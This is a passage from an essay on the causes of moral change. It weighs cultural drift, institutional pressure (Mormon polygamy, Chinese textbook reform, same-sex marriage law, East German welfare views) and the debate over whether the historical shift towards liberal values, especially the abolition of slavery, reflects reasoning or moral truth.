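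Prestige spreads the changes. In *The World Forager Elite*, Hanson argues that elites around the world talk until they agree, and authorities everywhere then follow them for fear of losing status. He compares this to a band of foragers who gossip their way to a decision. Drift need not be random. Hanson thinks that farming societies had to train people out of many forager habits, and that people are now returning to them, with more leisure, democracy and promiscuity and less war, religion and childbearing. *Morally Full Of Ourselves* adds that modern people are so rich that they may feel like the elites of the past, who set moral norms for whole communities and not just for the people around them. Hanson expects this feeling to widen people's moral circles too.

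In *Are The Smart Blind To Adaption?*, Hanson raises three objections to the rival explanation that intelligent people spread liberal values by persuasive argument. He says this explanation predicts a random walk instead of a steady trend. He also says it is hard to find relevant arguments that were not available long ago, and that ancient societies should not have been so illiberal if intelligent people always found liberal views more plausible.

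The objection about old arguments is a good one, as Gregory of Nyssa's sermon against slavery shows, but the other two are weaker. If people generally find the arguments on one side more convincing, opinion should move steadily towards that side. Conformity can also explain why ancient societies stayed illiberal. In the equation above, a view with better arguments still dies out if too few people hold it at the start. Its long absence is therefore poor evidence that the arguments for it were weak, though something else must eventually have raised its support above the threshold.

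Hanson's evidence for a world elite culture comes mainly from regulation. He observes that countries copied one another's rules on radio spectrum and human cloning, and that most of them changed their response to COVID-19 at about the same time. But an official may copy a foreign rule to avoid blame without sharing the values behind it, and the countries were all facing the same virus. Jackson and Medvedev found that the values of national publics moved apart between 1981 and 2022, especially on personal freedom and obedience. Elites may still have converged. If they did so by copying one another, Galton's problem applies, and their agreement is little more evidence than a single opinion would be.

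Liberal values may be well founded even if Hanson is right. He argues that they are maladaptive, meaning that societies that hold them will shrink or decline, but a norm can be just and still lower the birth rate. Hanson also allows that intelligent people may always have found liberal norms more plausible, and that harsh competition between cultures kept societies from adopting them. If so, weaker competition let people act on views they already found convincing, and reasoning could still have driven the change.

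Hanson expects small religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, to dominate the world in a few centuries. They have been doubling every twenty years, and at that rate a group would grow about 33,000-fold in 300 years. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* replies that the Amish may rediscover liberal values as they grow. If they did so without copying their neighbours, that would be much better evidence of shared reasoning than any present agreement among elites.

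### Sauer's case for moral improvement

The philosopher Hanno Sauer also explains moral change by cultural evolution but reaches a far more hopeful conclusion. In *Moral Teleology* (2023) he argues that social change is biased towards moral improvement. Each generation passes on only some of its norms and institutions, and Sauer thinks the filters are "morally non-neutral", so that better norms are somewhat more likely to get through and improvements build up. He does not think that progress is guaranteed or that history has a final goal.

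Several processes filter moral views as they pass between generations and societies. As societies grow, more people gain the benefits of cooperation on fairer terms. Scientists discredit false beliefs about differences between groups, and social movements demand rights for people who lack them. Some people try new ways of living together, which shows others that an old restriction was unnecessary. Sauer holds that institutions preserve these changes. A country can therefore keep a moral improvement even if most of its citizens could not explain the reasons for it.

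Sauer, an antirealist, thinks moral progress doesn't require moral facts. Some realists say that only such facts can explain why societies have moved from disagreement to agreement. Sauer answers that there was no initial disagreement, because people in different cultures and periods have always shared basic values. This answer doesn't explain real changes in moral views, such as a slaveholding society's later rejection of slavery. Curry and colleagues found that people nearly everywhere praise the same seven kinds of cooperation, but a society can praise all seven and still hold slaves.

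It is also hard to show that the filters favour better norms and not just the norms that won, because people judge past changes by their present standards, as McCluskey warned about the moral circle. Sauer's theory is easier to test where a new norm has effects that both its supporters and its opponents care about. After decades of campaigning by moral reformers, Americans banned alcohol nationally in 1920. They saw smugglers and gangsters profit, and repealed the ban in 1933. They corrected the mistake without a culture dying out, which Hanson's account leaves little room for.

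But the harm done by Prohibition was visible within a few years. Hanson worries most about falling fertility, which can take generations to weaken a society. He suspects intelligent people see the immediate benefits of a liberal norm much more easily than its long-term harms. Sauer's filters are most believable where people can compare the results of different norms within a lifetime. Where the results take centuries to appear, a society may keep a harmful norm simply because admired people hold it.

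## Laws, schools and coercion

Governments, schools and churches can change moral views faster than parents can, because they act on a whole population at once. A government can punish an act, have teachers condemn it, or lead people to believe that everyone else already disapproves of it. Some people will obey without agreeing. If they or their children later come to agree, why they do so affects what their agreement is evidence of.

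### From compliance to conviction

Suppose a country forbids teachers to cane pupils. Mr Hall, who has caned boys for twenty years and thinks it does them good, stops because he would otherwise lose his job. His opinion has not changed, but it may over the next few years. He has to keep order in other ways and may notice that his class behaves no worse. He may prefer to think he gave up caning because it was cruel, not because he was afraid. His colleagues no longer defend caning in the staffroom, so he stops hearing the arguments for it. When he retires, a young teacher who has never seen a cane takes over his class.

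Mr Hall's discovery about the class is the only influence that gives him a reason to change his mind. If he had defended caning as the only way to keep order, he now knows that he was wrong, and he might never have found out without the ban. The other influences would have worked just as well if the government had made caning compulsory. So a person who obeys a law out of fear can come to agree with it with or without a good reason.

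The Mormon Church's abandonment of polygamy is a well-documented case of people complying with a rule and later coming to believe in it. Church leaders publicly announced the practice in 1852 and taught that God had commanded it. Congress banned it in the western territories in 1862, and in 1879 the Supreme Court ruled that religious belief was no defence. An 1882 law took the vote away from polygamists and allowed men to be imprisoned for living with more than one wife. Hundreds were. In 1887 Congress dissolved the Church as a legal corporation and allowed the government to seize most of its property. The Supreme Court upheld that law in May 1890.

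Four months later the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, issued a declaration known as the Manifesto, which advised members not to enter any marriage that the law forbade. He later told them that God had shown him what would happen if they continued plural marriage, including the loss of their temples and the imprisonment of their leaders. Some leaders kept secretly approving new plural marriages until 1904, when the Church began to expel people who entered them. In a 2011 Pew Research Center survey of American Mormons, 86 per cent called polygamy morally wrong and 2 per cent called it morally acceptable.

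Forethought lists this case, along with the spread of democratic values in Germany and Japan after 1945, as an example of outward pressure that eventually changed what people believed. But this shift could have happened without many individual Mormons changing their minds. The Church had fewer than 200,000 members in 1890 and has more than 17 million now, so nearly all of today's members descend from later generations or from converts, most of whom came from societies that already disapproved of polygamy. A group can also come to agree because the people who disagree leave. Many of those who insisted on polygamy left or were expelled, and some of their descendants still practise it in separate communities.

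### What schools teach

Nobody knows what Mormons would think of polygamy today if Congress had not acted against it. To measure how an institution affects people's views, researchers need to compare similar people whom the institution treated differently for reasons unrelated to their opinions.

A reform of Chinese high-school textbooks allowed such a comparison. Between 2004 and 2010 the government introduced a new politics course with the stated aim of shaping pupils' beliefs. Provinces adopted it in different years, and only for pupils just starting high school, so those a year ahead kept the old books. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, compared the two groups using a survey of nearly 2,000 Peking University students from 29 provinces.

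Opinion may have been changing anyway, so comparing pupils who used the new books with those who used the old ones would not isolate the books' effect. Suppose that in one province 50 per cent of the last class with the old books trust the courts, and 62 per cent of the next class, which uses the new ones, do. In another province, which kept the old books in both years, trust rises from 55 to 59 per cent. Trust in the first province would presumably also have risen by 4 points without the new books, so the books account for the other 8. Economists call this method difference in differences.

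Students who used the new books were more likely to see China's political system as democratic, to trust officials and to doubt that an unrestrained market is best. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation for both democracy and trust. Having parents in the Communist Party was associated with a difference of only a tenth of a standard deviation in views of Chinese democracy. Cantoni and colleagues estimate that the new books persuaded about 20 per cent of the students who would not otherwise have held the government's preferred views.

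The survey's design and results suggest that the students were not just reciting what they had learned for the university entrance examination, which also covered the new material. The survey avoided questions that looked like examination questions, and the students' answers varied a good deal. The new books also urged more concern for the environment and stressed the unity of China's ethnic groups, but they had no significant effect on students' environmental views or on the majority's overall attitudes to minorities. Students who were only giving the approved answers would probably have given them on these subjects too.

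It is harder to say whether the books persuaded students by giving them reasons. They taught facts, such as how villages hold elections, as well as values, and the researchers could not separate the effects of the two. The new edition also dropped a section on the virtues of a market economy. A student who became more sceptical of markets may have thought carefully about everything in the books, but the government had decided what to include.

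The survey reached students within a few years after they left school, so it cannot show whether the new views lasted. It also found no significant effect on whether students reported voting or protesting, though Chinese students have little opportunity to do either.

### What people believe others accept

A law can also change perceived norms, meaning what people think their neighbours believe. This matters most where people have been publicly misrepresenting their own views.

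Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, measured perceived norms and personal attitudes separately. Before the United States Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage in June 2015, they gave people an invented expert opinion that the Court was either very likely or very unlikely to rule in favour. People who read that a favourable ruling was likely were more accepting of same-sex marriage, and thought that other Americans were more accepting too.

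The Supreme Court's actual ruling on gay marriage had a narrower effect. Tankard and Paluck questioned 1,063 people in five rounds before and after it. Afterwards, people thought other Americans had become more supportive, but their own attitudes did not reliably change. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, Tankard suggests personal opinions are harder to shift because they are tied to other views, such as religious ones. The ruling applied to the whole country at once, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison. It also covered only weeks.

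Eugene Ofosu, Eric Hehman and colleagues looked at a longer period and found a different result. Massachusetts legalised same-sex marriage in 2004, and 34 other states followed before the Supreme Court extended it to the rest. According to McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* (2019), the researchers used data from about a million people who took online tests of bias over 12 years. The tests measured bias directly, by asking people how they felt about gay people, and indirectly, by timing how quickly they sorted words and pictures. Both kinds of bias had been steady or falling before a state legalised same-sex marriage, and then fell about twice as fast.

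This does not prove that the laws caused the faster fall. Suppose bias in a state falls by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in four successive years, for reasons unrelated to the law. If the state legalises same-sex marriage halfway through, the average yearly fall will be 1.5 points before the law and 3.5 after it. States probably legalised when opinion was already moving quickly, which would produce this pattern. Hehman says there is some evidence that the laws changed attitudes, but accepts that changing attitudes may also have led to the laws.

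European countries also changed their laws at different times, which allows a similar comparison. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* describes research that found the same pattern there, with attitudes to gay people improving before legalisation and faster after it. Legal recognition of same-sex couples in a European country raised the share of people who agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish by an estimated 3.6 percentage points. That was about a third of the total rise over the period, so most of the change had other causes.

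The American findings conflict less than they seem to, because Tankard and Paluck looked for a change within weeks, while Ofosu's team followed attitudes for years. Where a decision was made may also matter. In the 15 states that had not legalised same-sex marriage themselves, anti-gay bias rose just after the Supreme Court's ruling. A national sample could miss that rise if attitudes elsewhere were improving. People may accept a change more readily from their own legislature or courts than from distant ones, though opposition was already strongest in those 15 states.

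*Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage* describes four responses that Andrew Flores and Scott Barclay think a new law can produce. Support for the group it protects may grow (legitimacy) or shrink (backlash). Supporters and opponents may move further apart, or the law may change little because it only reflects what people already thought. The review finds that research on same-sex marriage generally favours legitimacy.

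Abortion provides a test in the opposite direction. In 2022 the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion nationwide since 1973. Soon afterwards, researchers who study the Court's influence wrote in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* that they had found its major rulings change perceived norms, sometimes dramatically, but not personal opinions. Pew's polls fit this finding, with 61 per cent of Americans saying abortion should be legal in all or most cases shortly before the ruling and 63 per cent saying so two years after it. A court seems to have little power to change minds quickly on a question that people have argued about for fifty years.

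### Marriage rules and family ties

An institution can also change people's values unintentionally. From late antiquity, the branch of Christianity that became the Roman Catholic Church forbade men to have more than one wife and banned marriage between cousins, eventually including quite distant ones. The psychologist Joseph Henrich, who helped develop this account, says the Western Church "bumbled on" to its mixture of rules. Harvard Magazine's *Can the Catholic Church Help Explain Western Psychology?* describes the result as small households, late marriage and weak ties to the wider family.

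In *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues argue that people who could no longer rely on a clan had to deal with strangers, which over centuries made them more individualistic, more trusting of outsiders and less conformist. To test this, they compared how long each population had lived under the Western Church, and how strong its traditional kinship ties were, with surveys, experiments and records of behaviour. Longer exposure to the Church was associated with weaker kinship ties and the predicted psychological traits, both across countries and across regions of Europe.

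*Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) reports on some behaviour that is hard to fake. For years, diplomats in New York could ignore parking tickets without being punished. Those from countries where more people marry their cousins were more likely to get tickets and less likely to pay them.

If Schulz and colleagues are right, the effects have lasted since the Church began to relax its marriage rules in the thirteenth century. But their evidence of cause is weaker than the Chinese study's. Regions did not come under the Church at random, and those it reached early also differed from the others in their trade, towns and governments. Galton's problem applies too, because the hundreds of European regions followed the rules of one Church and so are far from independent cases.

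The theory would still explain some of the appeal of liberal values without relying on any argument for them. A person who expects little from her clan has an obvious reason to want individual rights and fair treatment by strangers. One of the researchers, Jonathan Beauchamp, warns against treating this as an improvement, since close families also support their members when money runs out. But a cause that isn't an argument can make people better reasoners. People who conform less judge more independently, so their later agreement is better evidence.

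### After the pressure has gone

One test of whether people reasoned their way to a view is whether they keep it after the pressure to hold it ends. Germany comes closest to a controlled version of this test. After 1945 the Allies divided the country according to where their armies stood and what they agreed in bargaining. For four decades the East lived under a Communist government that controlled schools and the press and provided for people from childhood to old age. In 1990 East Germans came under West German institutions almost overnight.

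Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, used a large household survey that asked Germans in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people who need care. In 1997, after allowing for differences in income, education and work, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to say it should be only or mostly the state. East Germany had become poorer than the West and gained from public spending, but the money flowing to its regions explained only about a quarter of the gap.

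How long people had lived under Communism made a large difference. Among those born after 1975, who had known it only as children or young teenagers, the gap between East and West was 3 to 11 points, depending on the question. Among those born in 1930 or earlier, it was 21 to 49 points. East Germans were also more likely to believe that social conditions determine how a person's life turns out, a view their government had taught them.

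Fear cannot explain answers that people gave seven years after the government had fallen. Even East Germans who later said they had joined the protests against it in 1989 and 1990 tended to favour the state more than West Germans did. By 2002 the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attributed about two-thirds of this to people changing their minds and the rest to younger cohorts replacing older ones. They calculated that, at the same pace, the gap would close 20 to 40 years after reunification.

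When the survey repeated the questions in 2017, convergence had slowed sharply. On help for the sick, for example, the gap had shrunk by only 1.5 points in 15 years, to 9.8 points. At that rate it would take another 98 years to close. People who answered in all three years had, on average, hardly moved closer together since 2002, so most of the convergence since then came from younger generations replacing older ones.

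Communism's influence on Germans' views of the state may fade more slowly than one would expect. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with an Eastern parent were significantly more likely to want the state to support families, and there were signs of a similar difference on state support in old age. Being born in the East made no detectable difference once the researchers took parents into account. These young people never lived under Communism, but some seem to have learned the Communist view of the state from their parents.

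The East German view therefore partly passes the test, although a dictatorship had promoted it. Habit may partly explain why East Germans kept the view, but some may also have kept it because they had seen public provision work and thought it better than what replaced it. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that, if so, West Germans should have wanted public provision too, unless they lacked the same information. West Germans became more favourable to the state on all five questions between 1997 and 2017. They may have been learning from their own experience of events such as welfare cuts and the 2008 financial crisis.

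The two populations also differed before the division. Their average incomes had been almost equal before the war, but Sascha Becker and colleagues have documented other differences. Around three million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked a powerful state may have been the most eager to leave. Their departure could explain part of the gap, but not why it was larger among people who had lived longer under Communism, unless older people who disliked the state were especially likely to leave.

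### Laws made by people who were already persuaded

Institutions are often created by people who were convinced by an argument. After two decades of public debate, about 60 per cent of Americans supported same-sex marriage shortly before the Supreme Court ruled in its favour. In such cases, the law spreads and protects a conclusion that many people have already reached. Defenders of moral progress say the same about the abolition of slavery and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

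Force can spread a moral view that other people reached by reasoning. In 1856 the Republican Party called polygamy and slavery "twin relics of barbarism", and many of its supporters argued that polygamy degraded women. Mormons who gave up polygamy to save their temples were not responding to that argument, but the people threatening them may have been. Those people had mixed motives, however. Congress also wanted to break the Church's political power, and its 1887 law against the Church took away the vote that women in Utah had held since 1870.

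A historian would therefore need to know why legislators supported a law to tell whether it was reasoned or simply imposed. By Hassan's demanding standard, argument changes a person's view only if the person meets a sound argument, recognises that it is sound, and adopts the conclusion for that reason. Letters, diaries and private votes may show whether legislators met this standard or wanted money and re-election. The historian would also need to know what ordinary people privately thought before the law, and whether its opponents were free to argue against it. If most people already agreed, the law imposed the view on only a minority. If critics risked prison, as they did in East Germany, the lack of public objections is weak evidence of how strong the case was.

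If the same schools could have taught the opposite view just as successfully, then by Goldman's condition their pupils' agreement is no evidence for either view. Germany's division suggests that governments can do a good deal to shape opinions about welfare in either direction. The Chinese reform suggests that this power has limits, since the same books changed students' trust in officials but not their concern for the environment. Nobody has tested whether it is easier to teach pupils that cruelty is wrong than that it is right. If it is, the difference might come from better arguments, or from a sympathy for suffering that pupils already had when they started school.

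## The historical shift towards liberal values

Over the past few centuries, and fastest in the last two, people in much of the world have turned against slavery, torture, conquest, absolute rule and the legal subordination of women. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) calls the common direction of these changes liberal and takes it as evidence for moral realism. He uses "liberalism" to mean recognising people as moral equals, promoting respect for individual dignity and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence, rather than the programme of any party.

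Whether people were discovering moral truths during this shift is easily confused with whether reasoning alone would have led them to liberal values, true or not. Philosophers have mostly argued about the first question, but predicting what an artificial mind would value requires an answer to the second.

### Huemer's case for realism

Huemer cites changes on nine issues: war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, racial segregation, torture, execution and colonisation. Europe's murder rate, for example, fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Medieval rulers could execute people for gossip or for stealing cabbages. In 1804 the vice-president of the United States killed a former Treasury secretary in a duel over insulting remarks. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were by the time Huemer wrote.

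Huemer doubts that cultures drifted into these changes by chance, because the changes all fit one coherent outlook, have moved in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society. He sees a similar pattern in science. Ancient Egyptians thought that the Earth was the offspring of Sky and Moisture, while the Iroquois thought that a muskrat had made the continents by piling mud on a turtle's back. Scientists everywhere now give the same account of how the Earth and its continents formed. Huemer expects that if people can grasp moral truths even dimly, societies that began with different moral errors will converge in the same way.

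Huemer thinks most people learn their morals from their culture rather than working out moral truths for themselves, but a few are slightly less biased than their neighbours and get a little closer to the truth. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Later reformers, who took Locke's toleration for granted, could extend it to atheists. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they reason better than their opponents and because intelligent, reflective people often hold influential positions.

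This mechanism requires very little insight from anyone. If each generation closes a tenth of the gap between its values and the moral truth, less than half the gap will remain after seven generations and about a tenth after 22. But the arithmetic would be the same if reformers were moving towards something other than the truth, such as the rules under which most people feel safest. Steady movement towards liberal values therefore suggests that something has been pulling societies that way, but it doesn't show whether that something is moral truth.

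The shift has also not been very steady. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries' values have recently moved apart. Huemer wrote that democracy seemed poised to take over the globe, but it has since lost ground in many countries. Hopster suspects that selection bias and a Western viewpoint exaggerate the trend, but he accepts that enough of it is real to need explaining.

### Hopster's replies

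Hopster identifies three challenges in Huemer's paper for antirealists:

- **Scope.** Natural selection is too slow to explain recent changes. Americans turned against segregation within a few decades, and not because racists had stopped having children.
- **Coincidence.** If unrelated causes had changed people's views on each issue and in each country, they would hardly all have pushed in a liberal direction.
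- **Inference.** The argument for widening the moral circle needs the premise that no relevant difference separates outsiders from insiders, and Huemer thinks people must have grasped this by intuition.

Hopster concedes the point about scope but denies that it is a problem for most antirealists, since antirealists such as Street leave room for culture and reflection. He answers the inference challenge by appealing to consistency reasoning, but admits that such reasoning can also lead people to exclude others.

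Hopster answers the coincidence challenge by arguing that the changes were not independent. If views on each of Huemer's nine issues were equally likely to move either way, the chance of all nine moving in a liberal direction would have been 1 in 512 if they moved independently, but 1 in 2 if they could only move together. Hopster points out that slavery was usually a racist practice, so people who attacked either slavery or racism had reason to attack the other. Campaigners for racial equality and for sexual equality in the United States both appealed to rights, and they influenced each other even when they did not support each other's cause.

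Societies also influenced each other, through force, negotiation and the appeal of their way of life. French revolutionaries had the American example, and India's independence movement inspired others. Many countries became richer, healthier and better educated at about the same time, and all lived through the consequences of two world wars. Industry and global trade gave them similar problems, such as how people of different ethnicities could work together, and similar problems often have similar solutions.

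This largely removes the coincidence, but it leaves the direction harder to explain. Hopster himself says that the links between movements explain why views on different issues moved together, not why they became more liberal. He attributes this direction to shared problems and to lessons from history, above all from Nazi rule. But slavery also solved a problem, the shortage of labour in the colonies. And the Allies defeated Germany because they had more men, oil and factories, not because they had better arguments, so people might have drawn different lessons if the Allies had lost.

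Hopster also thinks it counts in antirealism's favour that it can explain moral regress and divergence as easily as convergence. But if a theory fits every outcome equally well, no outcome is strong evidence for it. His case is stronger where he names particular causes, because historians can check whether those causes were present.

### Self-interest and empathy

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, proposes that values have shifted in a liberal direction because most people dislike being bullied. He follows anthropologists who think that early humans, like chimpanzees, lived under tyrannical dominant males until the other men banded together against them. No recorded group of nomadic foragers lets one grown man give orders to another. Farming later produced large populations and rulers with armies, whom a small group of men could not overthrow. Since then, majorities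 have pushed for better treatment whenever they had the power to. The liberal trend is therefore partly a return to an older way of life.

Self-interest does not directly explain why powerful people extended rights to others, so Cofnas adds three causes. People tend to empathise with those they live among. A successful revolt encourages other groups to make the same demands. As governments become better at preventing violence, people become less used to it and more disturbed by it.

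Cofnas's account explains some details that Huemer's does not. The American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, and nobody thinks Americans disapproved of murder less before then. Some of Huemer's evidence may therefore reflect better policing rather than better values. Concern for outsiders has also lagged far behind concern for fellow citizens. In a 2017 poll of likely American voters, 57 per cent thought the government spent too much on foreign aid and 6 per cent thought it spent too little, although aid made up less than 1 per cent of the budget. One would expect this lag if people won rights mainly by demanding them, because foreigners have little power to demand anything.

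The account explains less well why people gave up an advantage. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a reading of the state's new constitution, which declared all men free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas uses the case to show that one group's success inspires another. Freeman's own interest explains why she went to court, but not why the court agreed with her. White colonists had stated their demand as a general principle, and she asked the court to apply it to her.

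Cofnas argues that neither self-interest nor empathy tracks moral truth, since empathy evolved to help our ancestors care for relatives and exchange favours. He concludes that convergence on liberal values by itself supports neither realism nor antirealism.

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts this history but thinks it undermines only Huemer's kind of realism, on which moral truths hold regardless of what anyone wants. He thinks it leaves intact what he calls "Enlightened Self-Interest Realism", the view of Thomas Hobbes and his followers that moral truths are about how people can best achieve their own ends, including ends that come from sympathy. If oppressed people tend to revolt, oppressors will do better in the long run by treating them fairly. On this view, people who became liberal out of self-interest were moving towards moral truth.

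Many realists would refuse to call this realism, since it makes moral truth depend on what people want. Arvan also admits that some tyrants and slaveholders may have profited from oppression all their lives. The theory seems to give such a slaveholder no reason to free his slaves unless he cares about what will happen after his death. Arvan claims that the history supports his kind of realism because the theory predicts how convergence happens. But an antirealist can accept all those predictions about people's interests without calling them moral truths.

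### The argument from contingency

*Contingency, sociality, and moral progress* (Leffler, 2024) extends Street's argument from evolution to culture. On Huemer's view, people know moral truths by intuition, and these truths have no effects in the world. Leffler calls an influence on our moral views contingent if it does not reliably connect them with such truths, as when we imitate our friends. Contingent influences have done much to shape our moral views, and this presents Huemer with a dilemma. If the influences are unrelated to the moral truths, our views are almost certainly wrong. If they do lead us to those truths, we need an explanation of how, and Leffler thinks any such explanation will compare badly with those of ordinary social science.

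Leffler compares Huemer's theory with a theory that trade makes countries think better of each other and so become more peaceful. The trade theory predicts more peace where trade has grown, but Huemer's theory gives no way to predict when or where anyone will intuit a moral truth. It also assumes that there are moral truths and a faculty for knowing them, which other explanations do without.

This argument does not refute other forms of realism. Leffler assumes that moral progress has occurred and exempts realists who think that moral properties have effects. On their view, slavery could have ended partly because it was bad, just as a bridge can collapse because it was weak.

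Leffler is right that Huemer's theory does not explain why Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 rather than centuries earlier. His claim that almost any moral view might become fashionable is less convincing. If that were true, it would be surprising for moral views to move in the same direction for centuries, and Huemer's coincidence challenge would apply again.

### Why arguments against slavery began to work

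Abolition is a good test of these theories because historians know a lot about who opposed slavery, when and why. People condemned slavery long before anyone ended it. Gregory of Nyssa attacked it in about 380, and four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, most of them Quakers, signed a protest against it in 1688. In 1772 Lord Mansfield, England's chief justice, freed James Somerset, whose owner meant to ship him to Jamaica. The historian Orville Vernon Burton notes that many people wrongly concluded the ruling had abolished slavery in Britain. Quakers set up the first British abolitionist organisation in 1783, and the Committee for the Abolition of the Slave Trade followed in 1787.

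Huemer can explain some of this delay, because he expects reformers' views to be only slightly ahead of their neighbours'. But Gregory's views were far ahead, and his sermon changed nothing. According to The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah found that people had argued against slavery, duelling and footbinding long before behaviour changed. He thinks the change came when these practices began to seem dishonourable.

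Hopster prefers an explanation by the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argues that people accepted slavery because they could not imagine doing without it, not because they failed to see that it was wrong. A Roman who proposed freeing every slave would have had to say who would work the mines and the great estates. By the 1780s, most British workers earned wages, so readers of abolitionist pamphlets could see from daily life that an economy did not need slaves. This greatly weakened one of the main objections to abolition, that slavery was necessary, although the moral argument against slavery had not improved.

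Pleasants does not claim that slavery had become unprofitable. The historian Eric Williams made a similar claim in 1944, arguing that slavery in the British sugar islands was already in decline and that ending it served British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape (1999) report in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that historians now regard this thesis as discredited. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising.

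Wage labour, as an alternative to slavery, may have been necessary for the abolitionist argument to succeed, but it cannot be the whole explanation either. The Dutch had a commercial economy with plenty of hired workers well before the British did, yet they never built a large abolitionist movement and kept slavery in their Caribbean colonies until 1863.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

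After Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, it tried for sixty years to end the trade by other countries. Kaufmann and Pape call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 British people died in the effort, mostly from disease, and that it cost an average of 1.8 per cent of national income a year. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent in 1850, while its competitors went on importing slaves.

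These figures count against self-interest as the explanation, but they overstate the sacrifice that voters knowingly made. The naval, legal and diplomatic effort cost only 0.05 per cent of national income. By far the largest costs were lost business, at 0.55 per cent for the slave trade and its supplies and 0.54 per cent for exports to the British West Indies. People notice forgone profits much less than taxes. Still, Parliament argued over the cost of the naval patrols and could have ended them. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), Gwee and Tan studied the votes on ending the patrols and found that members supported them mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle.

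Kaufmann and Pape found that the core of the abolitionist movement consisted of middle-class Protestants outside the Church of England, who wanted to root out corruption in English society and saw the slave trade as part of it. Their principles were therefore not quite an impartial concern for humanity. The abolitionists also benefited from the balance of power in Parliament, where established politicians sometimes needed their support. If this is right, even the British decision owed a good deal to a religious outlook and political bargaining.

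Outside Britain, persuasion mattered much less. Ships carried an average of 525,000 slaves per decade across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850, despite agreements several states had signed. Britain paid some governments to give up the trade and coerced others. It fought a short war against Brazil in 1850, and Brazil began to enforce its ban on slave imports that year. Cuba followed in 1867, also under British pressure. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade.

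Force and negotiation then helped to create a norm. *In the Cause of Humanity*, a history of humanitarian intervention, describes how decades of treaty-making produced a growing international consensus, especially from the mid-1840s, that slavery was a crime against humanity. Some scholars doubt that the abolitionist campaign is a good model for later interventions, and *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from it that liberals should use force sparingly. Because force helped produce the consensus, it is poor evidence that other governments had found the abolitionists' arguments convincing.

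### Whether abolition had to happen

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argued that abolition was not inevitable. Brown, who wrote *Moral Capital*, a study of how British abolitionism began, rejects the view that good arguments and economic growth made abolition likely enough to happen sooner or later, even if events in the 1780s had gone differently.

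Brown's explanation relies heavily on the American Revolution. During the quarrel over independence, British and American writers accused each other of hypocrisy about slavery. Britain's defeat then made many people anxious about the nation's character, and opposing the slave trade became a way to restore its reputation. Independence also split the planters. Slaveholders in Virginia and Jamaica could have lobbied Parliament together if the American colonies had stayed in the empire.

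In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says he used to be more sceptical about the influence of the Enlightenment, humanism, sentiment and evangelical Christianity, but now thinks they noticeably deepened an existing bias against slavery. On this view, the Revolution gave people an occasion to act on a dislike that many already felt.

Those who think abolition was likely can point out that opposition to slavery arose in several places at almost the same time. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, French reformers founded an antislavery society in 1788, and enslaved people in what is now Haiti rose in revolt in 1791. This suggests that no single event was decisive and that the Atlantic world of the late eighteenth century was ready for an antislavery movement, though not that every society would eventually have become ready.

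Industry does not make slavery impossible either. Nazi Germany, one of the most advanced economies in the world, tried to build a world in which industrial states kept slaves. In 1944 it had more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war, most of them forced laborers.

### How many independent abolitions there were

Slavery is now illegal in every country, and Huemer gives abolition dates for 49 of them. These dates are much weaker evidence of shared reasoning than 49 independent decisions would be. If the countries' decisions correlated at 0.5, they would be equivalent to about two independent decisions under the formula for correlated judges. The 0.5 is only a guess, so looking for abolitions that happened independently of each other is more informative.

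The British and American antislavery movements were not independent. Thomas Clarkson, a founder of the London committee, learned much of what he knew about the slave trade from a book by Anthony Benezet, a Quaker teacher in Philadelphia. When Kaufmann and Pape call the French and American decisions to stop importing slaves independent, they mean that Britain did not force them. French and American reformers had still read many of the same books as British ones.

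Haiti has a better claim. Its people freed themselves by force, and the French government extended emancipation to its other colonies in 1794, partly to keep them loyal during a war. Napoleon restored slavery in most of those colonies in 1802. But enslaved people hardly need a moral argument to want freedom. The Haitian Revolution therefore strongly supports Cofnas's view that people resist oppression, but it is weak evidence that reasoning leads people to oppose slavery when they have nothing to gain from ending it.

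Korea is a more useful case because it had little contact with the West. The Confucian scholar Yu Hyŏngwŏn argued in the seventeenth century that people should not inherit slavery from their parents. In 1801 the government freed about 66,000 of its own slaves, without any British pressure. The government also had a practical motive, since many of these slaves had run away and the rest brought in declining revenue. Private slavery remained legal until 1894, when reformers abolished it while Japanese troops occupied Seoul.

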